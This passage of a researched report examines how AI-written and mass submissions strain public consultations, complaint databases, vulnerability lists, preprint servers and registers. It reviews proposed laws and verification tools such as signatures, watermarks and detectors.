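### What US lawmakers have proposed

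The Administrative Conference of the United States, a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, took up the problem after the net neutrality case. Its 2021 recommendation, *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments*, suggested that agencies use software to group duplicates, publish their policies on such comments, and let people request the removal of comments that someone else submitted in their name. The three categories in the title are useful because they separate different problems. Mass comments may come from 10,000 people who mean what they say, and a computer-generated comment may be accurate and sincere, but a falsely attributed comment deceives the agency about who sent it, even if a person wrote it.

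Congress has since considered two bills called the Comment Integrity and Management Act. The House passed the first, which reached the Senate in May 2024 but never became law. Representative Clay Higgins, a Republican from Louisiana, introduced the second, H.R. 9643, in 2026. He said his concern predated AI and came from finding identical comments under false profiles, according to the House Oversight Committee's *Markup Wrap Up* (2026). The table is based on the text of the U.S. House's *Comment Integrity and Management Act* (2026).

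| Clause | What it would require | Deadline after enactment |
|---|---|---|
| Human check | Agencies verify "to the greatest extent possible" that a human submitted each electronic comment | None given |
| Mass comments | Agencies decide, where practicable, whether a comment is part of a mass campaign, and label it | None given |
| Guidance | The White House budget office tells agencies how to do both | 240 days |
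| Agency policies | Each agency sets a policy on posting and considering computer-generated and mass comments | 1 year, plus 60 days to publish it |
| Websites | Agencies update their systems, including Regulations.gov, the main federal comment site | 18 months |
| Report | Congress's auditor reports on how common computer-generated comments are, how to identify them and what effect they have | 2 years |
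| Limit on the law | Nothing in it affects how agencies consider mass comments | – |

As introduced, the bill also let an agency post a single sample of a mass comment with a count of the copies. The U.S. House's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9643* (2026), which the committee's chairman offered in July, drops that provision. This helps to expose fraud. In 2017 people discovered forged comments by searching the public record for their own names, which they couldn't have done if the FCC had published only a sample letter and a count.

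The committee approved an amended bill by 24 votes to 19 on 22 July 2026. According to Legis1, Republicans cast all the votes in favour and Democrats cast all the votes against. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2026) lists no later action, and the bill will lapse unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027.

H.R. 9643 doesn't cover local agencies, and even if it did, it probably would not have stopped the South Coast emails. A human check establishes that a person submitted the letter, but not that they are the person named in it, and the bill has no clause on false names. The bill also defines a mass comment as one of many that are identical or "substantively identical". That could include letters that AI has reworded, but an agency would need software that compares meaning as well as wording, and would have to decide when two people who simply agree count as a campaign.

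California went further with SB 1159, which the legislature passed with no votes against and the governor signed on 30 September 2026. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), an AI system is not a "person" who may comment or request records under the state's open-government laws. People may use AI for their own participation if they don't send far more than a person ordinarily would. The law also bans knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person contacted a government agency.

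That last clause is aimed at forged letters, but it covers only those made with AI. CiviClick says it didn't use AI, so a prosecutor would have to prove both that it did and that the senders hadn't agreed. A ban on submitting comments in another person's name without permission, by any method, would be simpler to enforce.

The law also lets agencies use detection tools that another California law requires AI companies to provide. *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote while considering the bill, describes these as tools for audio, images and video, so they would be of little use for checking an emailed letter.

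### A British service that writes objections

In the UK, the argument is about real residents who use AI to write their objections. The same committee analysis describes Objector, a service for people who oppose building plans near their homes. It scans a planning application for grounds for objection and ranks each as high, medium or low impact. It then drafts a letter, a speech for the planning committee and a video aimed at councillors. Hannah and Paul George, a couple from Kent, designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing a plan to turn a nearby building into a mosque.

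Planning officers in England are supposed to weigh the grounds of objections, such as traffic or noise, not the number of letters. But many councils have had rules that send an application to a committee of elected councillors once enough residents object, so a few extra letters can change who decides.

Councils have always received letters drafted by solicitors or residents' groups. A letter drafted by software is no more deceptive if the resident has read it and agrees with it. But if the software falsely adds that the resident has a child with asthma, the council has received false evidence.

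The larger problem may be the time officers spend checking letters. If 50 neighbours each use AI to write a letter with ten policy grounds, and an officer needs six minutes to check each ground, the letters take 50 hours. Without AI, the neighbours might have raised two or three grounds each. Some of the extra grounds will be valid points that the residents would never have found, so a council can't simply ignore them.

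### Software that reads the comments

Agencies also use AI to process the comments they receive. Lee's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* (2026) reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a generative AI tool to judge whether a commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation uses AI agents to sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. Some agencies are considering systems to screen out comments that AI may have written, according to a Bloomberg report quoted in Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026).

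Lee describes a legal risk for agencies that use AI. They must give reasons for their rules, and nobody can generally explain how current AI systems reach their conclusions. The risk is probably smaller when agencies use AI to sort comments than when they use it to decide on a rule, because courts review an agency's reasons for the rule and its answers to significant comments. Agencies also used junior staff and contractors to sort comments long before AI. The danger is that the software will hide a significant comment and nobody will answer it.

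Staff would struggle to notice this. Suppose 20,000 comments include 50 that raise a significant point, and the software finds 47 of them. To check its work, staff read a random 1,000 of the comments it set aside. They would have about a 14% chance of finding any of the three it missed. An agency can improve its odds by reading every comment that doesn't resemble any other, since significant points tend to appear in unusual comments. AI-written campaigns weaken that method too, because they make ordinary comments look unusual.

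Sorting responses by support and opposition creates a different problem, because it produces a vote count for a process that isn't a vote. If the 250 people at the South Coast meeting had split evenly, adding 20,000 emails against the rules would produce a chart showing 99.4% opposition. The chart would misrepresent the public even if the software classified every email correctly. A safer summary would list the arguments, note how many responses came from organised campaigns, and leave out the percentage.

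### Help with writing and checks on identity

Writing to an agency is hard for people who are short of time, write poorly in the official language or have a disability that makes typing slow. A chatbot can explain a 200-page proposal, find the part that affects a wheelchair user's bus route and turn a spoken complaint into a letter. Lobbyists have always been able to pay for that help. If agencies rejected every comment that looked machine-written, they would mainly silence people who can't afford a lawyer, while a firm running a campaign would rewrite its letters until they passed.

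Asking people who they are instead may deter some from commenting, such as a tenant complaining about a landlord or someone reporting an employer's pollution. Oakland Privacy, a campaign group that opposed SB 1159, pointed out that Californians can speak to a local board under an alias or without giving a name or address. It argued that an accurate check would probably violate commenters' privacy. The First Amendment Coalition, another opponent, argued that officials would probably have to question members of the public. It also feared that officials could declare an inconvenient person to be an AI and leave their comment out of the record.

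How much an identity check helps depends on what the agency does with the comments. Suppose a consultation receives 1,000 genuine comments and 9,000 forged ones. A check that stops 99% of the forgeries and deters 20% of the residents leaves 800 genuine comments and 90 forged ones, so the forged share falls from 90% to about 10%. That is a large improvement for a board that counts letters. For an agency looking for facts it didn't know, the check may be a loss, because the 200 missing residents could include the only one who knew that wheelchair users can't use the new bus route.

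An agency can avoid much of this conflict by accepting every comment as evidence but counting only those whose senders choose to confirm them. Staff would still receive an anonymous tenant's information, while a board member who wanted to know how many constituents had written would see only the confirmed number. The South Coast agency has said it is considering a secure portal for comments, which could work this way if people could still submit comments by the old route.

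### Citizen panels

Even a perfectly verified consultation doesn't measure public opinion, because the people who write in are the ones who care most or whom a campaign has reached. To form a citizens' panel, organisers instead write to thousands of randomly chosen addresses, then pick members from those who accept so that the group matches the population on characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members usually receive payment, hear from experts and campaigners, discuss the subject over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

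The organisers of Climate Assembly UK, which parliamentary committees commissioned, wrote to 30,000 households in 2019 and ended up with 108 members. Ireland's Citizens' Assembly had 99 members and a chair. In 2017, 64% of its votes favoured allowing abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66% of referendum voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The questions were different, but the assembly was a fair guide to public opinion on a subject where campaigners on both sides could easily have sent large numbers of consultation responses.

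A panel is well protected against machine-made participants, since members meet in person and nobody can volunteer. Recruiters can still take shortcuts. In 2018 the polling company that recruited for the Irish assembly found that one of its recruiters had signed up seven replacement members through personal contacts instead of knocking on doors. They joined after the abortion vote. Like opinion polls, panels have the weakness that most invited people decline. Fewer than 2,000 of the 30,000 households replied to the British invitation, and people with a free weekend and an interest in climate policy may have been more likely to accept.

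In a panel of 100 members, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 points, even if everyone invited agrees to join. A survey of 1,000 random residents is more precise and costs less than several weekends of meetings, but its respondents answer without hearing the evidence, so many would be guessing about a proposal as unfamiliar as a sales target for heat pumps.

A panel also cannot replace an open consultation as a source of facts. If one resident in 5,000 installs water heaters, a panel of 100 has about a 2% chance of including an installer. At that rate, the South Coast region would have about 3,400 installers, and any of them could have told the agency in an open consultation that older apartments lack the wiring for a heat pump.

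## Which public registers and databases are exposed?

How exposed a register is to machine-generated entries depends on who may add a record, what evidence they must supply, who checks it and what someone risks by making a false entry. Most other public records fall between a consultation, which has to accept letters from anyone, and a census, which accepts one form from each address on its list.

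In England, a parent normally registers a birth in person within 42 days. The hospital or midwife reports the birth separately to the health service, so the registrar can compare the two accounts, and lying to a registrar is a crime. A chatbot wouldn't be much help to someone trying to register an invented child, because they would have to face an official and also get a false report into the health service's records.

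Land registers have a further protection, because nearly every plot already has an owner. A false entry displaces a real person, who has a strong reason to complain. Fraudsters do sometimes impersonate owners to sell or mortgage a particular house, but they would earn nothing from thousands of entries for houses that don't exist.

Databases that accept entries from the wider public lack these protections. An extra complaint or wildlife photograph doesn't displace anyone, so no particular person has a reason to object to it.

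| Register | Who may add a record | Evidence demanded | Who checks it | Cost of a false entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Births, England | Usually a parent, in person | Separate report from the hospital or midwife | Registrar | Prosecution |
| Land, England and Wales | Usually a buyer's solicitor or conveyancer | Signed deed, identity checks | Registry staff | Prosecution, loss of the property |
| Companies, UK | Anyone who has verified their identity | Proof of identity, £100 fee | Registry staff and software | Prosecution, though rarely |
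| Consumer finance complaints, US | Anyone with an email address and a mobile phone | The person's own account | The company complained about | Usually nothing |
| Software vulnerabilities (CVE list) | Several hundred approved organisations | Description of the flaw and the product | The organisation adding it | Embarrassment |
| Research papers (arXiv) | Registered authors | The paper | Volunteer moderators | Loss of the right to submit |
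| Protein structures (Protein Data Bank) | Researchers | Experimental data | Expert staff and software | Damage to a career |
| Wildlife sightings (iNaturalist) | Anyone with an account | Usually a photograph, date and place | Other users | Loss of the account |

Exposure also depends on the reward for getting an entry accepted. From 2,288 candidate services in 12 countries, *Characterizing Agentic Flooding of Government Services* (Schmitz, Hammond and Chan, 2026) identifies 84 cases in which officials or a reputable outside source blamed AI for more requests or more complicated ones. Some German social courts, for example, attributed most of a 55% rise in cases in 2025 to AI-generated claims.

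These cases don't prove that AI caused the surges. In 58 of them, the link to AI was made by officials, who may find it a convenient explanation for a backlog. Only some of the surges began around the time of ChatGPT's release in November 2022. In almost every case, AI wrote the text and a person submitted it by hand. Schmitz and colleagues expect the greatest near-term risk where a successful request is worth money but the paperwork used to put people off. US complaints about credit reports fit that description well.

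### Consumer complaints in the United States

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) takes complaints about banks, lenders and credit bureaus, which keep records of people's borrowing. It forwards each complaint to the company, which normally has 15 days to respond, and lists the complaint in a public database. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Response Annual Report* (2026), complaints rose from about 352,400 in 2019 to 1.66 million in 2023, 3.19 million in 2024 and 6.64 million in 2025. In 2025, 88% of them were about credit reports.

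*The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (Liang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) estimates how much of the text in 687,241 complaints from January 2022 to August 2024 came from AI. It doesn't classify individual complaints, because detectors for single texts are unreliable. Its method comes from an earlier study of academic peer reviews, *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Liang, Izzo and colleagues, 2024), and relies on AI models using some words much more often than people do. After ChatGPT's release, sentences in one conference's reviews were nearly 35 times as likely as before to contain "meticulous" and nearly ten times as likely to contain "commendable".

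For the complaints, the team worked in three steps:

1. They counted how often each word appeared in complaints from 2021, before ChatGPT existed.
2. They had an AI model reduce complaints to an outline and write them out again in full, then counted the words in the results.
3. They calculated which mixture of the two kinds of writing best matched the words in later complaints.

Suppose that a word appears in one of every 1,000 sentences that people write and in 20 of every 1,000 that AI writes. In a new batch of complaints, it appears in four of every 1,000. The share of AI sentences is then

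(observed rate − human rate) ÷ (AI rate − human rate) = (4 − 1) ÷ (20 − 1) ≈ 16%

This rearranges the formula for fake survey answers. Unlike a pollster, the researchers measured the human and AI rates in advance, so only the share is unknown.

The real calculation uses many words at once. Let P(x) be the probability that a person would write a sentence *x* with those words in it, and Q(x) the probability that an AI model would. The researchers choose the share α that gives the highest value of

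the sum, over all sentences, of log[(1 − α)·P(x) + α·Q(x)]

They choose the share that makes the observed sentences most likely. To calculate P(x), they multiply together the human rate of each listed word that appears in the sentence and one minus the human rate of each listed word that doesn't. They calculate Q(x) the same way from the AI rates. One sentence containing "meticulous" doesn't prove AI use, since people use the word too, but an excess of the word across thousands of sentences is measurable.

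The estimate was 1.5% before ChatGPT's release, when the true figure should have been about zero. It reached 15.3% in August 2023 and 17.7% in August 2024. When the team tested the method on mixtures with a known share of AI text, its estimates were about two points too high (12.2% for a true 10%, for example), so the last figure was probably nearer 16%. But the method misses heavily edited AI text and text from models that write more like people, so Liang and colleagues suggest treating their results as a lower bound.

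These are shares of sentences, and they don't show whether the complaints are true. Someone who struggles to write English and uses a chatbot to describe a real mistake raises the figure as much as a company inventing one. The estimated share was slightly higher in areas with fewer graduates, 19.9% against 17.4% elsewhere, which Liang's team took as a sign that AI might help people who find it hard to complain. *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief* (Wang et al., 2026) cites research in which complaints written with ChatGPT were more likely to win relief, so such help may work.

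### Copied letters and credit washing

Copying makes those estimates harder to interpret. In *How the CFPB Complaint Database Was Overrun* (2026), a report prepared with an AI model, fraud analyst Frank McKenna compared all 3.8 million complaint texts that the CFPB had published by July 2026. He found that 43% are word-for-word copies of at least one other, apart from details such as dates and amounts. The share rose from 3.2% of the texts from 2015 to 59.3% of those from 2025. In total, 204 letters and their close variants account for 23% of the texts.

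One letter, which begins "In the quiet humdrum of everyday life", appears 5,097 times. McKenna believes AI wrote it, and 55% of the copies came from Texas. The method that Liang's team used can't distinguish thousands of copies of one AI-written letter from thousands of letters that people each wrote with a chatbot. This might explain some of the odd differences between states, such as the estimates of 29.2% for Arkansas and 2.6% for West Virginia. In a small state, a single credit repair company with many clients could change the figure.

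These estimates also depend on the writing that researchers use as a baseline. *AI evaluation may bias perceptions* (2026) calculates the same kind of estimate for academic papers twice for each country and field, once against a pooled baseline and once against earlier papers from the same group. A similar test could compare each type of complaint with earlier complaints of that type.

Many of the copied letters concern identity theft. Under US law, a credit bureau must block a debt from someone's record within four business days once the person reports that a thief ran it up. Some people, and companies they pay, use this rule to remove genuine debts, a practice called credit washing. The number of published complaints citing the rule rose from 52 in 2015 to 140,101 in 2025. In one group of 9,617 such letters, 9,345 had unique wording, which suggests that software had reworded the same letter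 to get past duplicate checks. On 10 August 2026 the Federal Trade Commission brought a case against a credit repair network, alleging that it had filed identity theft reports without its customers' knowledge.

McKenna concludes that the strategy works. Companies granted non-monetary relief, such as deleting an entry, on 45.8% of the complaints that used widely copied letters and on 20.6% of the others. That comparison probably exaggerates how much the letters help. About 90% of the copied complaints named one of the three big credit bureaus, compared with 40% of the others, and credit reporting complaints win this kind of relief far more often than most. In 2025 the rate was 40% for credit reporting and 5% for bank accounts. If the bureaus granted relief on 45% of complaints and other companies on 8%, whether or not the letter was copied, copied complaints would succeed 41% of the time and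 the others 23%. Most of the gap would then come from which companies people complained about.

Much of the copying can be done without AI. Letters cost $5 to $15 online, and mail-merge software adds each customer's accounts. Only 103 of the 3.8 million complaints still contain a chatbot's opening line, though anyone who deletes that line leaves no such trace. Complaints also nearly tripled between 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. The bureau's annual report blames bad actors using language models and AI agents, mainly because complaints rose as these tools arrived.

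Social media can produce a surge in complaints without AI or any change in how companies behave. One letter misquotes a court case from 1926 to argue that a debt doesn't exist. It had circulated for about two decades when a TikTok video promoted it in November 2024, and a paid online community followed in January 2025. Of the 32,012 complaints containing its wording, 28,263 arrived in 2025. Anyone using complaint counts to measure harm would have mistaken the effect of a popular video for a sudden wave of bad debts.

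Most of the people behind the complaints are real. In 2025, the CFPB sent companies about 6.0 million complaints, and in about 5.4 million cases the company confirmed that the person was a customer and answered the complaint. Companies returned about 469,800 because they suspected fraud, and one credit bureau made more than 90% of those returns. That bureau may attract more fraud than its competitors or may label complaints as suspected fraud more freely, since the CFPB found that companies applied its response categories differently. The harm therefore comes partly from the volume of complaints and partly from false claims by real people, and nobody has published a reliable measure of the false claims.

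### What the complaints bureau changed

In February 2026 the CFPB added three pages of notices that people must click through before they can file a complaint, according to Bloomberg Government's *CFPB Makes Industry-Friendly Changes to Complaint Database* (2026). The notices tell people to dispute an error with the credit bureau first. Filers must also attest that their complaint is truthful and supply identifying details, according to American Banker's *CFPB warns consumers about filing credit bureau disputes*. In June the CFPB announced that people creating an online account must verify an email address and a mobile phone number, and that anyone acting for somebody else must disclose it. It also plans to check addresses.

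These checks make filing harder, but they don't show whether a complaint is true. Verifying a phone doesn't establish that it belongs to the person named in the complaint, and a credit repair company can ask its clients to enter the codes. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC), a consumer advocacy group, argues that the extra steps will put off people with real grievances, and that the high number of complaints reflects widespread errors in credit reports. Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB announces major overhaul of consumer complaint system* (2026) sets out both positions. The number of complaints doesn't show who is right, because errors and abuse both increase it.

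The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) stopped publishing the text of consumer complaints on 14 August 2026, according to Consumer Finance Monitor's *CFPB ends publication of consumer complaint narratives and data visualizations* (2026). The CFPB said that the texts were one-sided, that publishing them harmed companies' reputations, and that it could not in practice verify them. It moved the already published texts to its freedom of information library. NCLC's *Trump Administration Removes Consumer Reports from Public Database* reports Consumer Action's objection that people use these accounts to expose and avoid financial problems.

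Ending publication keeps misleading letters away from readers, but it doesn't keep them out of the bureau's files or complaint counts. It also makes abuse harder to find. McKenna's report appeared the next day, and outsiders can't repeat his comparison on new complaints unless they obtain the texts some other way.

### Software vulnerabilities

False reports waste checkers' time, but true ones can take up even more. The CVE list gives each publicly known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to the same flaw. The US National Vulnerability Database adds a severity score and a list of affected products, which security teams use to decide what to fix first. In February 2024, before AI tools were finding flaws in large numbers, the agency that runs the database largely stopped adding this information, and a backlog of thousands of records built up within months.

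Reports usually reach the software's developers before they reach either database. The developers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, paid people who found flaws in it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project, ended the payments in January 2026 after a run of worthless reports, many of them written with AI. He said that fewer than one in 20 of the reports from 2025 described a real vulnerability.

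Better AI models create a different problem, because many of the flaws they find are real. Suppose a project receives 100 reports, checking each one takes two hours, and fixing a real flaw takes ten. If 5% of the reports are real, the developers need 250 hours. If 60% are real, they need 800 hours, more than three times as much, even though the database has become more accurate.

Ending payments can discourage people who send guesses hoping for a reward, but it does little about accurate reports. Limiting how many flaws each person may report would be dangerous, because attackers can use the same AI tools to find the flaws that nobody has reported. A project can instead ask for a working demonstration and a proposed repair with each report. That moves some of the work to the sender, although a developer still has to check that the repair doesn't break something else.

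### Research papers

Scientists post papers on arXiv before journals review them. arXiv's volunteer moderators check whether a paper is scholarly and in the right subject, but not whether its results are correct. Monthly submissions roughly doubled in two years, to 40,363 in September 2026. On 1 October arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. In its announcement, *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (2026), arXiv called the cap a stopgap and said moderators were seeing more "thin papers of narrow scope".

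Times Higher Education reported in *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) that submissions rose again in October, to a record 42,152. One month isn't enough to judge the cap, because submissions might have risen further without it. But a cap of this kind can have only a limited effect. Suppose that in one month 900 people submit one paper each, 80 submit two and 20 submit five, making 1,160 papers. A limit of two per person cuts the total to 1,100, about 5%. If AI then enables 10% more people to write papers, the total rises to 1,210. Researchers who work together can also get around the cap by taking turns to submit.

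The cap spreads moderators' time more fairly, which is a reasonable aim because the main harm here is lost checking time, but it also restricts productive researchers who write every word themselves. arXiv had earlier tightened its rules on review articles and position papers in computer science, relying on peer review elsewhere to filter them, according to The Decoder. A social science archive required authors to link a verified researcher profile and paused new submissions about AI for 90 days, except for papers a journal had already accepted. Pausing a whole subject is crude, but it takes moderators no time to apply.

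### Protein structures and wildlife photographs

The Protein Data Bank is an international archive of the three-dimensional shapes of more than 200,000 proteins and other large molecules. It accepts only structures that come from experiments. AI can now predict a protein's shape from its chemical sequence, and Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has produced more than 200 million predictions. Separate databases hold these under their own labels. If the archive had included them, almost all of its entries would be predictions. The predictions are useful, and because they are labelled, they don't contaminate the experimental record.

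Since 2008 the archive has also required depositors to supply the experimental data behind a structure, so other scientists can check it later even if a fake gets past the staff. In 2007 a group of crystallographers showed that the data behind a published structure of an immune protein lacked the traces that water leaves in a real crystal. Investigators later found that the scientist responsible, H. M. Krishna Murthy, had falsified or fabricated a series of structures. Someone using AI might invent more convincing data today, but they would have to make the data physically realistic as well as making the structure look plausible.

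Wildlife photographs come with much less evidence. On iNaturalist, anyone can post a sighting, and other users identify the species. A sighting becomes "research grade" if it has a date, a place, a photograph or sound recording, and enough agreement among users. Many of these records go into an international database that scientists use to map where species live. Users can judge whether a picture shows a particular butterfly, but not whether the photographer was ever at the recorded place.

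A generated picture of a common butterfly, tagged 50 miles north of its real range, would look like any other sighting. Ten such pictures over several summers could make the species appear to be moving north as the climate warms. False records do the most damage where the true number is close to zero, as with rare behaviours in surveys, because a few are enough to mislead.

An operator could ask for the original image file, but software can fake the details stored in it. It would be better to ask whether anyone else has seen the species nearby, or send a local volunteer to look. Scientists can also leave out unusual sightings from accounts with no history, though they would lose some real discoveries by beginners.

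### Companies

Until 2024, Companies House, which runs the UK's company register, had little power to reject false information, and forming a company online cost £12. To show how easy it was to register false details, the businessman Kevin Brewer formed a company in 2013 that listed Vince Cable, the minister responsible for the register, as a director. The government prosecuted Brewer, and in 2018 a court ordered him to pay more than £12,000.

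Since March 2024 Companies House has been able to question and reject filings. Since November 2025 new directors have had to verify their identity, and forming a company online now costs £100. A fraudster who wants 1,000 companies must therefore spend £100,000, up from £12,000, and find people whose identities will pass the check. Most of the false information in this register had nothing to do with AI. But a fee and an identity check don't depend on how convincing the paperwork looks, which matters now that AI can write plausible accounts for a business that doesn't trade.

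A fee that is small for a real business would be too high for someone disputing a $40 bank charge. Schmitz and colleagues found that governments can introduce fees and limits much faster than they can hire staff or redesign a service, but that these barriers often make access less equal. They also note that limiting the number of requests does little when each request becomes longer and more complicated.

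### What registers can borrow from statistical agencies

Linking records works wherever a second organisation has its own reason to know about the same event, as a hospital does with a birth. The complaints bureau already does a form of this when the company named in a complaint confirms that the person is a customer. But that company benefits if the bureau rejects the complaint. A check against a source with no stake in the result, such as postal or tax records, would be fairer, though matching errors would still affect some real people.

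The most obvious thing registers neglect to do is audit a random sample. The CFPB is right that it can't verify every complaint, since at two hours each, the 6.6 million from 2025 would take about 13 million hours, or a year's work for some 6,600 people. A random sample of 1,000 would take one person a year. Staff could ask the people named whether they had sent the complaint, as in the audit outlined for the South Coast emails, and then compare the disputed debt with the lender's original records. If nearly everyone could be reached, this would estimate the share of false complaints to within about three percentage points and do much to settle the argument between the bureau and the consumer groups.

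The same approach would suit iNaturalist and arXiv. iNaturalist volunteers could revisit a random selection of places, and experts could read 200 arXiv papers closely to find out whether papers with little substance are becoming more common. The approach would be less useful for software flaws, because developers have to check every serious report anyway.

Registers and databases can't randomly select who enters, as surveys do. A survey can ignore 39 homes out of 40, but a register has to record every birth, and a security team needs to hear about every serious flaw. Weighting is also hard to apply, because it needs a known total to match, and no list shows how many people had a mistake in their credit report last year.

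Registers also can't discard doubtful records as freely as surveys can. If a survey wrongly removes 1% of its genuine respondents, the others can usually stand in for them and the result barely changes. If the complaints bureau wrongly rejected 1% of the complaints it received in 2025, about 66,000 would go unanswered, and other people's complaints couldn't replace them. The bureau also couldn't accept only one form from each household, as the census does, because a victim of identity theft may need to complain separately about all three credit bureaus.

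## Can anyone prove that a record came from a person?

A public body that can't choose who sends it records has to check either the records or the senders. Each tool for doing this proves something specific, such as who released a file, which software made an image or whether a real person holds an account, but none proves that the person wrote an answer or believed it.

### Signatures and Content Credentials

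A digital signature shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since. To sign a dataset, a statistical agency runs it through a hash function, a calculation that turns a file of any size into a short string of characters. Changing a single digit in the dataset produces a completely different string. The agency signs the string with a private key, a long number that only it holds, and publishes a matching public key. Anyone who downloads the dataset can recalculate the string and use the public key to check that it matches the one the agency signed.

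The signature check fails if somebody changes an unemployment rate from 4% to 6% in a copy of the file, but it succeeds if the agency signed a dataset that already contained 100 fake answers, because the file is exactly what the agency released. The signature also depends on the agency keeping its key secret. In 2017 the Estonian government suspended the certificates on about 760,000 identity cards, which hold keys for signing documents, after researchers found a flaw that could let an attacker work out the private keys.

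Content Credentials apply the same idea to the history of a photograph or other file. They follow C2PA, an open standard that camera makers, photo-editing companies and AI companies use. A camera that supports it attaches a signed note to each picture, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. According to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026), image files that the company's model Claude produces will carry a signed note that Claude made or processed them, with nothing to identify the user.

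The credential is stored in the file's metadata, the information saved alongside the picture, so a screenshot doesn't include it. A photograph without one may be a fake whose maker removed the credential, but it may also come from an older camera or a website that strips metadata from uploads. If iNaturalist accepted only pictures with a camera's credential, it would turn away most of its contributors. A cheat could still photograph a picture of a butterfly on a computer screen, because the credential would correctly record that a camera had taken the photograph.

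### Watermarks

A watermark is a pattern that an AI model leaves in the content itself. IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, points out that an image's watermark can survive the loss of its metadata. A text watermark is a pattern in the model's word choices.

A language model writes one word at a time and often has several equally good options, such as "overcast" or "grey". Normally it picks one at random. Anthropic's method, a version of one that Google DeepMind published in 2024, instead bases the choice on a secret key and the preceding few words. Readers notice no difference, but someone with the key can check whether the words match the choices the key would have produced.

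In a simplified version of watermarking, a text has 100 places where two words would do equally well, and a key determines which word is used in each. A watermarked text matches the key in all 100 places, and any other text matches in about 50. If someone rewrites half of the watermarked text, about 75 places still match, and at least that many matches would occur by luck in fewer than one text in a million. But if an answer has only 16 such places, rewriting half of it leaves about 12 matches, and about 4% of unwatermarked texts would match at least that often.

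Watermarks work poorly on the sentence or two that people write in a survey, and they can't work at all on a date of birth, where only one answer is right. Even in a long text, Claude's watermark shows only that Claude was probably involved. Anthropic acknowledges that the watermark can't distinguish text Claude wrote from text Claude heavily edited. The lack of a watermark doesn't show whether a person or a different AI model wrote a text.

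Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) warned that companies that use Claude only to tidy or translate a press release could end up with an AI mark on it. When Claude corrects someone's grammar, nearly all the words are still the person's, and its changes may be too few for the mark to be detected. A mark is more likely with translation, because Claude chooses every word. Someone who has Claude translate their own survey answer will therefore submit marked text.

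Watermarking also works only if whoever runs the model cooperates. Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own computer, and someone with a little technical skill can switch off its watermark.

### Detectors and the problem of rare fakes

AI-text detectors look for signs of machine writing without a key. *Style as a Confound* (2026) sorts 13 public detectors into three groups by method. Some measure how predictable each word is, because AI models tend to pick likely words. Others compare the probabilities that language models assign to the text. The rest are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing.

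A detector with low error rates can be wrong about many of the records it flags if few records are machine-written. Suppose that 2% of 10,000 records are machine-written, and that a detector catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the others. It flags 190 of the 200 machine-written records and 98 of the 9,800 human ones, so only about 66% of the 288 flagged records are machine-written.

If *p* is the share of records that are machine-written, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of human records that it wrongly flags, then

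share of flags that are correct = *p*·*d* ÷ (*p*·*d* + (1 − *p*)·*f*)

The table gives the result for a detector that catches 95%.

| Share of records that are machine-written | 0.1% false alarms | 1% false alarms | 5% false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 91% | 49% | 16% |
| 2% | 95% | 66% | 28% |
| 10% | 99% | 91% | 68% |
| 40% | 99.8% | 98% | 93% |

A survey team could still use the detector to clean its data. Deleting all 288 flagged records would leave 9,712, ten of them machine-written. This would cut the machine-written share from 2% to 0.1%, but it would also remove 98 genuine answers. A benefits office can't discard doubtful records so freely, but its staff could phone the people whose records were flagged.

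*AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) measured false alarms by running two commercial detectors, GPTZero and Pangram, on application essays written before ChatGPT existed. Both very rarely labelled an essay as AI-written, but they made many more mistakes when essays labelled "mixed" were also counted. For GPTZero, counting those and accepting less confident verdicts raised the rate of false alarms about tenfold. This is a serious limitation for public data, because a person's answer that AI has polished or expanded is mixed text.

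False alarms also add up when one person writes several texts. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per text, a respondent who answers five open questions has about a 5% chance of being wrongly flagged at least once.

The worst published results for AI detectors concern people writing in a second language. In 2023 Liang and others tested seven detectors on English-exam essays by Chinese students. According to *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), the detectors wrongly labelled a large proportion as AI-written, and one flagged nearly 98%. They rarely mislabelled writing by native speakers. People writing in a second language tend to use common words in predictable ways, which some detectors wrongly classify as machine writing.

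Those detectors are now three years old, so the 98% figure is weak evidence about current commercial products. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) recounts that Turnitin, which sells detection software to universities, replied at the time that its tool was significantly less fair to non-native writers only on texts below its 300-word minimum. Hardly any survey answers are that long, so the reply offers survey researchers little reassurance. The same paper notes anecdotal reports that both people and detectors mistake autistic people's writing for AI.

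Even a modest difference in false alarm rates between groups matters if a survey team deletes the flagged records. Suppose 10% of respondents write in a second language, and the detector wrongly flags 5.5% of them and 0.5% of everyone else. The overall false alarm rate is still 1%, but 54 of the 98 people wrongly flagged are second-language writers. In a survey about migrants' housing, deleting those writers' records could do more damage than the fakes would.

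### What the EU requires AI companies to mark

The EU makes AI providers responsible for marking, whereas the US comment bill would have government agencies check for themselves. Article 50(2) of the EU AI Act requires providers to mark the audio, images, video and text that their systems generate in a form that software can read, and to give people a way to check for the mark. This has applied since 2 August 2026 to systems launched from that date. The EU amended the Act in summer 2026 to give providers of older systems until 2 December. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, according to Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*.

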